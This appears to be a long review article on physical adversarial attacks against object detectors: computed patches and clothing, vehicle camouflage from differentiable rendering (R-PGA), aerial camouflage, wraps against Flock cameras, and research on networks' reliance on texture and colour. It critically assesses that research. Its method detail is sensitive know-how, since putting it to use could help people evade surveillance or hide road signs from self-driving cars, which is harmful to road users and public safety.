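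Zuxuan Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, computed patterns to fool several detectors, individually and in combination, and tested them on posters and sweatshirts. They found that the patterns could also fool other detectors and work in the physical world, but less reliably than attacks on classifiers do.

These early clothing results may also depend on who wore the garment and how. Researchers who reviewed the field found that clothing tests rarely varied the wearers' height or weight, or how they wore the clothes, as reported in VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020). A pattern that works on a slim person in a fitted shirt might not work on someone whose coat hangs open.

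Another practical drawback is that the patterns are garish, so a guard would notice what the software had missed. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing* (2025) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until heating elements in the fabric bring out a hidden pattern in less than a minute. The shirt is also meant to fool infrared cameras.

### Patches that keep their pattern at a distance

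With funding from the US Air Force's research office, Bagley and colleagues tried to make patches that still work at a distance, where fine detail blends together. Their program divided the patch into a few thousand clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours and gave every pixel in a cluster the cluster's average colour.

Suppose a cluster contains four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the program replaces all four values with 0.5. If a distant camera then blends them into one pixel, it still records 0.5, so blending doesn't change the brightness inside the cluster. Colours still mix where clusters meet.

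Earlier researchers had fixed the clusters before computing the pattern. Bagley and colleagues recomputed them after each adjustment of the colours, so they needed a gradient through the clustering itself. They assumed that a small change in a pixel's colour doesn't move it to another cluster, which makes the gradient easy to find. In a cluster of four pixels, for example, raising one pixel's value by 0.04 raises the average by 0.01, so each pixel has a quarter of the influence on the cluster's colour.

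In image files, their best patch reduced YOLOv2's AP to 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for the 2019 pattern. When the team clustered the pixels of an ordinary patch after computing it, the AP was 30.6%, so clustering helped only as part of the computation.

Their physical test was more careful than most. People never stand in exactly the same way twice, so the team used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities. They showed every patch on the same screen in front of the cut-outs, under controlled lighting, and filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. They also showed plain black and random noise on the screen as size-matched controls, which few physical tests include.

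The computed patches lowered YOLOv2's scores more than the controls did, and the clustered ones beat the 2019 pattern at most distances and angles. The team graphed these scores but gave no overall success rate. The effect tended to shrink with distance, though with large, unexplained jumps. YOLOv2's scores for the cut-outs also fell at long range when the screen was black, so a missed detection at 9 metres might have little to do with the pattern.

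Real people were harder to hide. When volunteers turned, moved sideways or stretched out their limbs, the clustered patch and the 2019 patch both failed in most cases. These tests used YOLOv2, the detector the team had used to compute the patches. The team also ran physical tests on other detectors, but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". In image files, the clustered patches had also worked well against the smallest versions of YOLOv5, but the largest version still had an average precision of about 78%.

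Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear a printed patch, 24 centimetres square, indoors. They ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles (facing the camera and turned 30 degrees to either side). They describe the success rates as high, and highest at 1 to 1.5 metres with the wearer facing the camera, but they give the rates only in a chart. They call 1.5 metres "far-range", although a wall-mounted security camera is usually further from the people it films. At half a metre, most cameras would capture little more than the wearer's torso, and the patch would cover a good part of it.

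Yan and colleagues also don't name the detector used in their physical trials, so it is unclear whether the attacker had access to it. Their paper assumes an attacker who can see only a detector's final output, but they computed each patch with full access to one of the eight detectors in their study. In image files, patches reduced average precision (AP) on the detector they were computed on to 0.9% for YOLOv2, 7.0% for the much newer YOLOv9 and 28.4% for Faster R-CNN. Every combination of patch and detector gave an AP below 45% on the same set of photographs. The patches transferred between detectors much better than Bagley and colleagues found, but Yan and colleagues report no test with printed patches that would show whether this holds outside image files. Their physical trials compared the volunteers only with people wearing no patch.

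### How to compute a pattern for a vehicle

A flat patch can disappear from view when a vehicle turns, but some part of an adversarial camouflage always faces the camera. Designers start with a 3D model of the vehicle and a texture, which is a flat image that wraps around the model. They use a renderer to draw the textured vehicle as a camera would record it from a chosen position, then paste the drawing onto a background and run the detector on the result.

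To improve the texture, the program needs to know how each of its cells affects the detector's confidence. Backpropagation through the detector gives the effect of each image pixel. A differentiable renderer, which is one that gradients can pass through, gives the effect of each texture cell on each pixel. The program multiplies the two and adds up the products over all pixels:

∂L/∂a = Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) · (∂xᵢ/∂a)

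Here L is the loss, a is the brightness of one texture cell and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. Suppose the cell supplies 0.6 of one pixel and 0.1 of another, and that brightening these pixels changes the loss at rates of +0.5 and −1.0. Brightening the cell then changes the loss at a rate of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 0.2. Because this is positive, brightening the cell would make the vehicle easier to detect, so the program darkens it slightly. The program repeats this for every cell, then moves the virtual camera and starts again. After thousands of rounds, someone prints the texture and fixes it to a scale model or a real vehicle.

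Early designers had no differentiable renderer, so Zhang and colleagues, in *CAMOU* (2019), trained a neural network to imitate an ordinary renderer and took gradients through the imitation. In 2022, FCA used a differentiable renderer to design a pattern covering the whole vehicle, so that the camouflage would still work from far away or with part of the vehicle hidden. DTA, published the same year, used a photorealistic renderer because real paintwork has shadows and reflections that simpler renderers leave out.

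Lou, Liang and colleagues argue in *R-PGA* (2026) that these methods still have two weaknesses. Driving simulators don't look enough like the real world, especially in their lighting, and averaging over viewpoints leaves some views in which the camouflage fails.

To deal with the first weakness, they replaced the simulator's vehicle with one reconstructed from photographs by 3D Gaussian splatting. This method represents an object as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs, each with a position, a shape and an opacity. The program adjusts the blobs until their rendered images match the photographs. Rendering is fast, and gradients can pass through it.

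In ordinary Gaussian splatting, the colour of a blob can vary with the viewing direction to reproduce highlights. An attack can exploit this by making the same spot on the door red from the left and green from the right, an effect nobody can print. Lou and colleagues therefore gave each blob a single surface colour and stored its roughness, its metallic sheen and the direction it faces separately. The program calculates the effect of light from these properties, so it can change only the surface colour and still show the same paint at noon or at dusk. Another model redraws the background to match the new light.

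The second weakness follows from the arithmetic of averages, as in the earlier example of a two-cell pattern that worked from two camera positions and failed from a third. When Lou and colleagues mapped the failures of three older methods, they found that all three tended to fail from the same angles. They attribute this to the vehicle's shape and to the parts that the camouflage doesn't cover. Their solution is to spend more of the computation on the difficult views. The program keeps a difficulty score s for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, based on a running average of the loss there, and picks combination i with probability

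P(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly it favours difficult views. With τ = 1 and only two views, scored 0.2 and 0.9, it would pick the harder view about two times out of three.

Both changes helped in simulation. The complete method reduced AP to an average of 6.8% across six detectors. Without the separate treatment of light, the average was 12.6%, and without the extra training on difficult views it was 9.7%.

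Lou and colleagues computed all the patterns with YOLOv3 and tested them in simulation on YOLOv3 and other detectors. The simulated car stood 5 to 20 metres from the camera in six kinds of weather and light. The table gives average precision (AP) for some of the detectors.

| Detector | Bare car | FCA (2022) | R-PGA (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used to compute the patterns) | 52.5% | 49.8% | 2.3% |
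| YOLOX | 74.0% | 65.5% | 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 57.1% | 35.1% | 2.2% |
| PVT, a transformer | 73.1% | 68.8% | 25.2% |
| GLIP, a large general model | 93.9% | 87.3% | 67.5% |
| DINO, a large general model | 89.9% | 89.0% | 74.2% |

The new camouflage almost eliminated detection by several models that the attacker hadn't used, but some of these were already poor at finding the simulated car without camouflage. The two that found the bare car most reliably, GLIP and DINO, were also the least affected by the camouflage. Lou and colleagues conclude that their method compromises even the most advanced large vision systems, but a car detected with an AP of 74% is far from invisible.

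For the physical test, they printed the patterns as stickers, put them on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5, and took about 1,200 photographs per pattern from all sides in three levels of light. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 91.3% for the bare car to 28.4% with the new camouflage. The best older method reduced it to 32.8%, so most of the drop was already achievable before 2026. The new camouflage was less effective in low light, where average precision was 36.4%, than in normal light, where it was 18.5%.

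The team didn't test a random pattern, but one of the older patterns can serve as a substitute. The stickers labelled DTA also covered the model in bold colours, and AP was still 83.3%, so a strange pattern alone can't explain most of the drop. It is less certain that DTA itself was this weak, because two of the paper's tables of simulation results differ on which scores belong to DTA and which to several other methods.

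The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the model car, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-sized one. That range might be relevant to a self-driving car or a roadside camera, but a surveillance drone usually works from further away. The physical test also used only YOLOv3, the detector the attacker already had. When Di and colleagues wrapped a real car in an older pattern, also computed with YOLOv3, the pattern had only a modest effect on other detectors.

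### Hiding vehicles from above

Armies were interested in these patches early on because aircraft and other large equipment are hard to cover with nets. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Den Hollander and colleagues (2020) placed computed patches on large military assets in aerial images and varied the patches' size, number and position. A patch covering only a small part of an object could hide the whole object from a detector. They concluded that patches were a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. They tested the patches on edited images, so their results do not account for printing, weather or the loss of detail with height.

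Du and colleagues tested printed patterns outdoors, on car roofs and on the ground around cars. The ground strips pushed one car's score below the detection threshold without covering any of the car, so the effect didn't come from hiding part of it. An attacker could therefore prepare a parking space and use it for any vehicle. Du and colleagues called the threat to the analysis of satellite images "palpable", but they photographed that car from a tenth floor, far closer than any satellite, and had full access to the detector.

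### Clothes and car wraps against street cameras

In August 2026 the security specialist Bill Swearingen presented noRecognition, a line of clothing and car wraps with computed patterns, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. The project drew a lot of attention because it targeted a commercial product, the number-plate cameras that Flock Safety has installed across the United States. By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for the clothes, according to *The Camouflage Hoodie* (2026), by the blogger rawveg.

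Swearingen worked with Donut Media, a motoring channel, to wrap a 2009 Toyota Yaris and drive it past a Flock camera. TechSpot quoted him as saying afterwards, "We proved it was effective." *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (Carscoops, 2026) gives a fuller account. The camera's software was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen said it saves no photograph when its confidence is below 75%. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows as well.

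The method worked against a commercial camera, but this doesn't establish that the pattern was responsible, because nobody reported a test with plain film over the body and windows. Windows help distinguish a car from a patterned box, so covering them with any material might have been enough. Covering them also blocks the driver's view, which makes the method unsafe to use while driving.

The claims for the clothing are broader and less well supported. Swearingen says that his patterns defeated 11 open-source surveillance algorithms. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* infers from this that the patterns can also fool police body cameras and devices that run Clearview AI's face recognition. That doesn't follow, because a commercial device may run a different model or process its images differently. Only five of the 11 models detect people, and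 the other six find or identify faces, according to a list in hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hobbyist's account of the project.

The same account reports that, in simulation, one model Swearingen had extracted from a deployed camera failed to detect the wearer in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). The project compares each pattern with a solid black garment of the same size, which is the right control. However, the account doesn't give the black garment's score in these tests, so readers can't tell how many of the 148 misses the pattern caused.

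Swearingen had access to the camera's own model, just as the academic researchers usually had access to the models they attacked. His case shows that an outsider can sometimes obtain a model by buying or taking apart the hardware, so assuming full access is sometimes realistic. But a street camera is easier to get than the software inside another army's drone.

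## The case that networks recognise things by texture and colour

Swearingen's garments and the earlier patches all use computed patterns. Some researchers think attackers often don't need to compute a pattern. They believe networks recognise objects largely by surface texture and colour, so any sufficiently unfamiliar surface may cause a mistake.

The argument starts from training, which keeps whatever lowers the loss. In photographs, leopards nearly always come with spots and fire engines with red paint. A network that has learned spots and red paint will label most of those pictures correctly without combining the parts of the animal or the vehicle into a whole. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put the point as a question: "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.)

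For this to matter, an object's surface must carry enough information to identify it, and networks trained in the usual way must rely on that information. The first condition is easier to show.

### A description of texture that leaves out layout

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to generate new samples of a texture from one example. They ran the example through VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to name objects, and recorded how strongly each filter responded at each position. For each layer they then computed a table of numbers called a Gram matrix:

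G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

Here F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. Each entry is the product of two filters' responses, summed over every position in the image, so it is large when both filters respond strongly in the same places. The sum does not show where those places are.

A striped image and an image split down the middle can have the same Gram matrix. In an image with four positions in a row, one filter might respond to dark patches and another to light ones. If dark and light alternate, the responses are (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1). The matrix entry for the dark filter with itself is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, the entry for the light filter with itself is also 2, and the entry for the two together is 0. If the left half is dark and the right half is light, the responses are (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1), and the three entries are again 2, 2 and 0.

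The matrix does record which features occur together. If both filters had responses of (1,0,1,0), their shared entry would be 2 instead of 0. In a real network, later filters also cover wider areas, and some would respond to the alternation. Matching the matrices of several layers therefore preserves the arrangement within small regions but loses it across the whole image.

To make a new texture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and used gradient descent to adjust its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of the example. For natural textures, the results were almost indistinguishable from the examples. When the example was an ordinary photograph, the result was a jumble of its local pieces.

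They also trained a simple classifier to name the object in a photograph using only the Gram matrix of the network's last pooling layer. The correct label was among its five highest-scoring classes (top-5 accuracy) for 87.7% of photographs, compared with 88.6% for the full network, so discarding the layout reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. But each filter that late in the network covers a large part of the image, and one filter might respond to an entire head. The result therefore shows that the arrangement of the network's features hardly matters for its accuracy, but it doesn't show that those features are surface textures.

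### Naming an image from small pieces

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, limited how much of the image each feature could cover. They replaced many of ResNet-50's three-pixel-wide filters with one-pixel-wide filters, which don't draw on neighbouring positions. Each final feature then depended on a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. Their model, BagNet, scores each square separately for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and averages the scores, so the positions of the squares don't affect the result.

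BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy using squares of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture's area. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels it reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 92.9%.

Averaging makes such small pieces useful. If one square favours the right class over a rival by 0.2 points on average, with a random variation (standard deviation) of 1 point, that square alone would pick the right class only about 58% of the time. Across 100 independent squares, the variation of the average shrinks to 0.1, so the same lead gives the right class about 98% of the time. Real squares overlap and resemble one another, which makes the gain smaller, but many weak clues can still produce a confident answer.

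Some of the clues networks use have little to do with the object. BagNet identified the tench, a large fish, partly from fingers against a greenish background, because photos of tench show anglers holding them up. It labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the green cucumber slices in it had edges like an apple's.

BagNet shows that ImageNet can be solved in this way, but ordinary networks might work differently. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, on photographs jumbled by the Gram matrix method. Its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the pictures very hard to recognise. They also blanked out parts of photographs, first one at a time and then all together. If a network adds up local clues independently, the loss from blanking all the parts together should equal the sum of the separate losses. For VGG-16 this was nearly true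 of parts more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper and more accurate networks, so the comparison with BagNet is weakest for them.

A patch of 33 by 33 pixels can also contain an eye, a leg or a beak, and BagNet relied heavily on such parts. These experiments are stronger evidence that networks use local information than that they use texture.

### The shape of one thing and the surface of another

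In most photographs, shape and surface point to the same label. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) made them conflict by filling 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects. A teapot had the dimples of a golf ball, for example, and a camel had zebra stripes. VGG-19's top answer matched the shape for 5 pictures, the surface for 4 and neither for the other 31, which included an aeroplane covered in otter fur that it labelled "hatchet". An odd surface was therefore usually enough to stop the network from recognising the shape, but the network seldom named the object the surface came from.

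When Baker and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the surface label and the shape label, the surface label had the higher probability in 23 pictures and the shape label in 17. The shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Military vehicles are man-made, so the results for animals may exaggerate how easily a new surface would disguise a vehicle.

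VGG-19 did even worse when the familiar surface was removed altogether. Its top answer was wrong for all 20 glass figurines, including a polar bear it labelled "can opener", and for all 40 line drawings. It ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of the drawings, probably because envelopes are also white with thin black lines. It did better on solid black silhouettes, with the correct label among its top five answers for 20 of 40.

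The last experiment tested which aspect of a silhouette the network used. When Baker and colleagues cut up six silhouettes and rearranged the parts, VGG-19's top five labels still included the correct one for five of the six, while people given one second to look named 23%. When they instead kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge, VGG-19 got none of the six and people got 92%. Six pictures is a small sample, and the sawtooth edge may have added a misleading texture, since the network's answers included poodles and terriers. Even so, the results suggest that VGG-19 used short stretches of outline and made little use of how they fit together.

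Geirhos and colleagues built a larger test with more natural-looking pictures, now known as the cue-conflict test. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, from 16 categories such as cat, car and aeroplane, and 48 pictures of textures such as elephant skin. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so that each network could recognise either cue alone.

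They then combined the pictures by style transfer. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels of a new image to bring its features closer to those of the object photograph at each position, which preserves the layout, and its Gram matrices closer to those of the texture picture, which supplies the surface. One result has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The team made 1,280 such images. Ten people saw each one for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons.

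The score, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network's answer matches the shape in 18 of 100 images, the texture in 62 and neither in 20. Its shape bias is 18 / (18 + 62) = 22.5%.

| Tested on cue-conflict images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
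| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 81% |

The gap between people and networks is too large to be due to chance, but the score can mislead because it leaves out answers that match neither cue. By the same formula, VGG-19 would have a shape bias of 56% (5 out of 9) in Baker and colleagues' test, although it recognised neither cue in most of the pictures. The score also depends on how the images are made. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) notes that the cue-conflict test draws on only three texture sources per class, and reports that people often disagreed about what the textures showed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.29 for the textures and 0.73 for the shapes.

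The last row of the table comes from an experiment on why networks rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that its texture no longer predicted its label. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had a top-5 accuracy of 16.4% on the repainted ones. The same design trained on the repainted pictures reached 79.0% on them, and its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the network trained on photographs. A BagNet limited to squares nine pixels wide reached 10.0% after the same training, compared with 70.0% on ordinary photographs, so the repainting had removed most of the local clues. A convolutional network can therefore learn to use shape when texture doesn't predict the label.

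Recent tests of similar networks also found a preference for texture over shape. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, measured a shape bias of 21.2% for ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image models still mostly follow texture on a small cue-conflict set. These tests measure which cue a network prefers when the two conflict. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the conclusion, based on tests that remove one cue at a time instead.

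### Unfamiliar surfaces without a computed pattern

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for reliance on texture in unaltered photographs, rather than in artificial images such as cats with elephant skin. They first ran ResNet-50 on 362,880 images of 56 kinds of texture, with no objects in them. It gave more than 25,000 of these images an object label with over 96% confidence. They recorded which textures led to which labels, then used this to assign a texture to each photograph in ImageNet's validation set.

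The networks were far more accurate on photographs with the usual texture for their class than on the rest, by up to about 66 percentage points. Hoak and colleagues also examined ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks confidently misclassify. More than 90% of these photographs had a texture other than the usual one for their true class.

Part of this result is circular, because the method assigns a texture by comparing the network's output for the photograph with its outputs for pure textures. If a network mislabels a photograph "honeycomb", the method will tend to assign it whatever texture the network associates with honeycombs, even if the mistake had another cause. When ten students chose among four textures for each of 200 photographs, they agreed with the method 61% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but too low to settle which textures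 the photographs contained.

*ImageNet-D* (2024) uses image-generating software to produce pictures of objects with a changed background, texture or material. This avoids the circularity because no one computed a pattern against the tested models' weaknesses in the way a patch designer does. Every model tested lost more than 16 percentage points of accuracy compared with ImageNet, and some lost 50 to 60. However, the overall figures combine the effects of changed backgrounds with those of changed textures and materials, and generated pictures may be unfamiliar to the models in other ways.

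### Colour

Colour and texture are separate properties, since a red brick wall and a grey one can have the same texture. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed only colour. They described each pixel by its hue, its saturation (how vivid the colour is) and its value, or brightness. Hue runs from 0 to 1 around the colour wheel, from red through green and blue back to red. They added one number to the hue of every pixel and another to every saturation, and left the brightness alone:

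new hue = (hue + δ_H) mod 1

new saturation = saturation + δ_S, limited to the range 0 to 1

A hue shift of 0.3 moves a magenta pixel from 0.9 to 1.2, which wraps round to 0.2, a yellow-green. Edges in brightness stay where they were, and a person can still recognise the object.

The attack tried up to 1,000 random colour shifts on each picture, beginning with changes of hue alone, and stopped when one caused a mistake. It cut the accuracy of a VGG16 network on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random change of hue caused a mistake on only a little over 14% of pictures. The 5.7% accuracy applies when an attacker can keep testing colours against the model, while the 14% is closer to the success rate of someone picking a colour blindly. Both tests changed the colour of the whole picture, whereas a painter can recolour a vehicle but not the road and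 trees around it.

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, measured how much shape, texture and colour can each contribute to recognition alone. They trained three networks on reduced versions of the same photographs. The shape network received a map of the object's outline and estimated depth, the texture network four grey squares cut from inside the object, and the colour network a scrambled picture that kept the colours but destroyed the shapes. The researchers also asked 109 people to name objects from the same reduced pictures.

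For one set, the team chose 12 classes that seemed to be defined by shape, including several vehicles. The shape network and the people both scored 90% on it. From texture alone, the network scored 84% and the people 49%. From colour alone, the network scored 71% and the people 16.8%, about twice what guessing would give. So even for objects that people know by their shape, colour and texture contain much information that people barely use. The comparison favours the networks, which had trained on hundreds of reduced pictures per class, while the people could consult only two ordinary examples of each. It also doesn't show how much an ordinary network, which can use shape, texture and colour together, would rely on colour.

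Ge and colleagues then combined the three networks and calculated how much each contributed to the final answer on iLab-20M, a large collection of vehicle pictures. Shape mattered most for boats, but colour mattered most for military vehicles, because in that collection they are "always green". A model that learned to associate military vehicles with green might have trouble with one painted desert tan or winter white, though the team didn't test this.

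More recent measurements show a smaller but substantial reliance on colour. Kihara and colleagues found that converting ImageNet photographs to greyscale reduced ResNet-34's accuracy from 73.9% to 62.4%. Geirhos and colleagues had found almost no loss from greyscale, but their networks only had to sort objects on white backgrounds into 16 broad categories, a task in which colour matters less than in telling apart 1,000 classes.

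Kihara and colleagues also trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary and stylised pictures together. Compared with the standard network, it had twice the shape bias (42.8%) but almost the same greyscale accuracy (62.5%). Reducing a network's texture bias therefore doesn't necessarily reduce its dependence on colour.

The effect can be larger for objects with a characteristic colour. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) describes a test of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, on 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable. Its accuracy fell from 81.02% on standard photographs to 51.25% on pictures of unusual colour variants, and a yellow aubergine shifted its prediction towards "lemon". The paper attributes the whole 30-point drop to colour. Some of the drop may come from other differences between the two sets of pictures, since the variants came from web searches for phrases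 such as "purple lemon" and the standard photographs came from an existing collection. The test also used one of the smaller versions of CLIP.

Baker and colleagues' silhouettes give a cleaner comparison because only the colour changed. VGG-19 included the correct label in its top five answers for 20 of the 40 black silhouettes, but for only 9 when they were red and 7 when they were white on black. It recognised a black cannon, but when the cannon was red, its top five included "fire engine" instead of "cannon".

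### Why training might favour surfaces

The success of stylised training suggests that the labels are one cause of networks' reliance on surface appearance. If surface appearance is enough to predict the labels in the training pictures, training does little to make a network learn anything harder. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may also be why the network used shape more for man-made objects than for animals. Sofas come in many fabrics, whereas leopards all have spots and their outlines change as they move.

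Many training programs crop photographs at random, which may make surfaces even more useful for recognition. Kihara and colleagues' program cut a random piece covering between 8% and 100% of each photograph and enlarged it to a standard size. A crop from a picture of a cat may contain only fur and none of the cat's outline, but the program still trains the network to answer "cat". Cropping can't be the whole explanation, though, because the team used the same crops for the network with twice the shape bias. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes that Hermann and colleagues' work in 2020 suggested that data and alterations such as cropping can matter as much as a network's design.

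A network's design may contribute to its reliance on texture through small receptive fields. A feature's receptive field is the area of the image that can affect it, so a feature that covers only a patch of fur can't respond to the animal's outline. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) describes a way to increase shape bias by spreading out the positions that a network's pooling layers combine, without changing its filters. A wide receptive field makes it possible for a network to use shape, but doesn't ensure that it will learn to. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only 22% after ordinary training, even though the receptive fields of its final features are wider than the whole picture.

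Finally, networks may learn features that are easy to pick up over more reliable ones. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. A simplified model with two features shows why availability matters. Suppose the outline always indicates the right label but produces a signal of strength 1, while the texture is right 90% of the time and produces a signal of strength 5.

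Both weights start at zero, and the first step of gradient descent raises each one in proportion to the average agreement between its feature and the label. This is 1 × 1 = 1 for the outline and 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for the texture. Each feature contributes its weight times its signal to the score, so the outline contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and the texture 4 × 5 = 20. When the two disagree, the texture therefore determines the classification, although the outline is more reliable.

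In this simple model, further training would slowly correct the imbalance, because the examples on which texture is wrong keep raising the outline's weight. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* reports that the preference for available features is stronger in networks that are not simple weighted sums and grows with depth. The cue-conflict scores fit the finding about depth only loosely. AlexNet, with 8 layers, has the highest shape bias of the four networks, but VGG-16 has a lower shape bias than ResNet-50, which has about three times as many layers.

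## The case that these attacks matter little in practice

Attacks with computed patterns may matter little on a road or a battlefield, even if they exploit networks' reliance on texture and colour. Sceptics mostly accept the laboratory results, but they doubt that one pattern can keep working as a camera moves, or against software the attacker has never seen. They also doubt that an army would bother with such a pattern when a camouflage net would be enough.

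### Stop signs from a moving car

Kurakin and colleagues had photographed their printed pictures nearly head-on. Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested the effect of changing the distance in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017). They used three standard methods to alter 100 photographs of stop signs so that the detector YOLO would miss the signs, and allowed much larger changes than earlier researchers had. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table gives the share of signs that YOLO detected.

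| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a slower search for small changes | 34% | 33% |

The two stronger methods roughly halved the detection rate from half a metre, but none of the alterations reduced it noticeably from 1.5 metres. The result at 1.5 metres is weak, because YOLO found only 28 of the 100 ordinary signs from that distance. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped develop the fast gradient sign method, thought the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*.

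Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it while YOLO checked two frames per second. YOLO labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over its recent frames, so a brief error wouldn't matter. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most positions. If nobody could, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

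Athalye replied for the AI company OpenAI about a week later in *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017). He agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, since enlarging one altered picture of a cat by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". But an alteration computed with expectation over transformation kept working across many sizes and angles. Athalye and colleagues extended this result to a solid object, a printed turtle, and Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to extend it to a full-sized sign filmed from a moving car. These experiments answered the objection about viewpoint, but only for classifiers whose internals the attacker could see.

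Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues thought that cropping each picture to the sign in the original tests had removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are also slightly off-centre, so the pattern shifts inside them. However, Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers for other networks, so the attack may also have failed because it did not transfer to these detectors.

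Within months, three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had made physical objects that fooled both detectors, though only with large changes. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then hid a stop sign from YOLOv2 outdoors in 72.5% of video frames with a poster and 63.5% with stickers. The same poster hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of frames, although they hadn't used that detector to design it. A majority vote over all the frames would therefore have missed the sign with YOLOv2 but found it with Faster R-CNN.

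These attacks worked at up to 30 feet. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers that distance in about 0.7 seconds, so it must detect the sign well before it gets that close. The experiments also did not establish whether the attacks would work on a finished product whose maker keeps the model secret.

### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested such products in four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose the three published attacks that had hidden physical signs from unfamiliar detectors, and rebuilt them because none of the code was public. They couldn't see the cars' software, so they computed each pattern on two openly available detectors. They drove the cars on the roof of a car park past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs, three times for each combination of car, sign and pattern.

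The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The attacks succeeded in 6.7% of runs, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. All the successes came from two patterns, which hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs. One of these attacks had succeeded only 18.9% of the time on unfamiliar models in its original paper, so this car was easier to fool than the academic models. The team suggests that the car's maker may have used an older design or tuned the system to avoid false alarms. Neither pattern worked on the speed limit sign, even with the same car.

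One possible reason for the low overall rate is that many cars store a sign's position once they detect it. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed during every stretch of the approach in which the car could detect it. If there are m stretches and the attack succeeds in each with probability x, then

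chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

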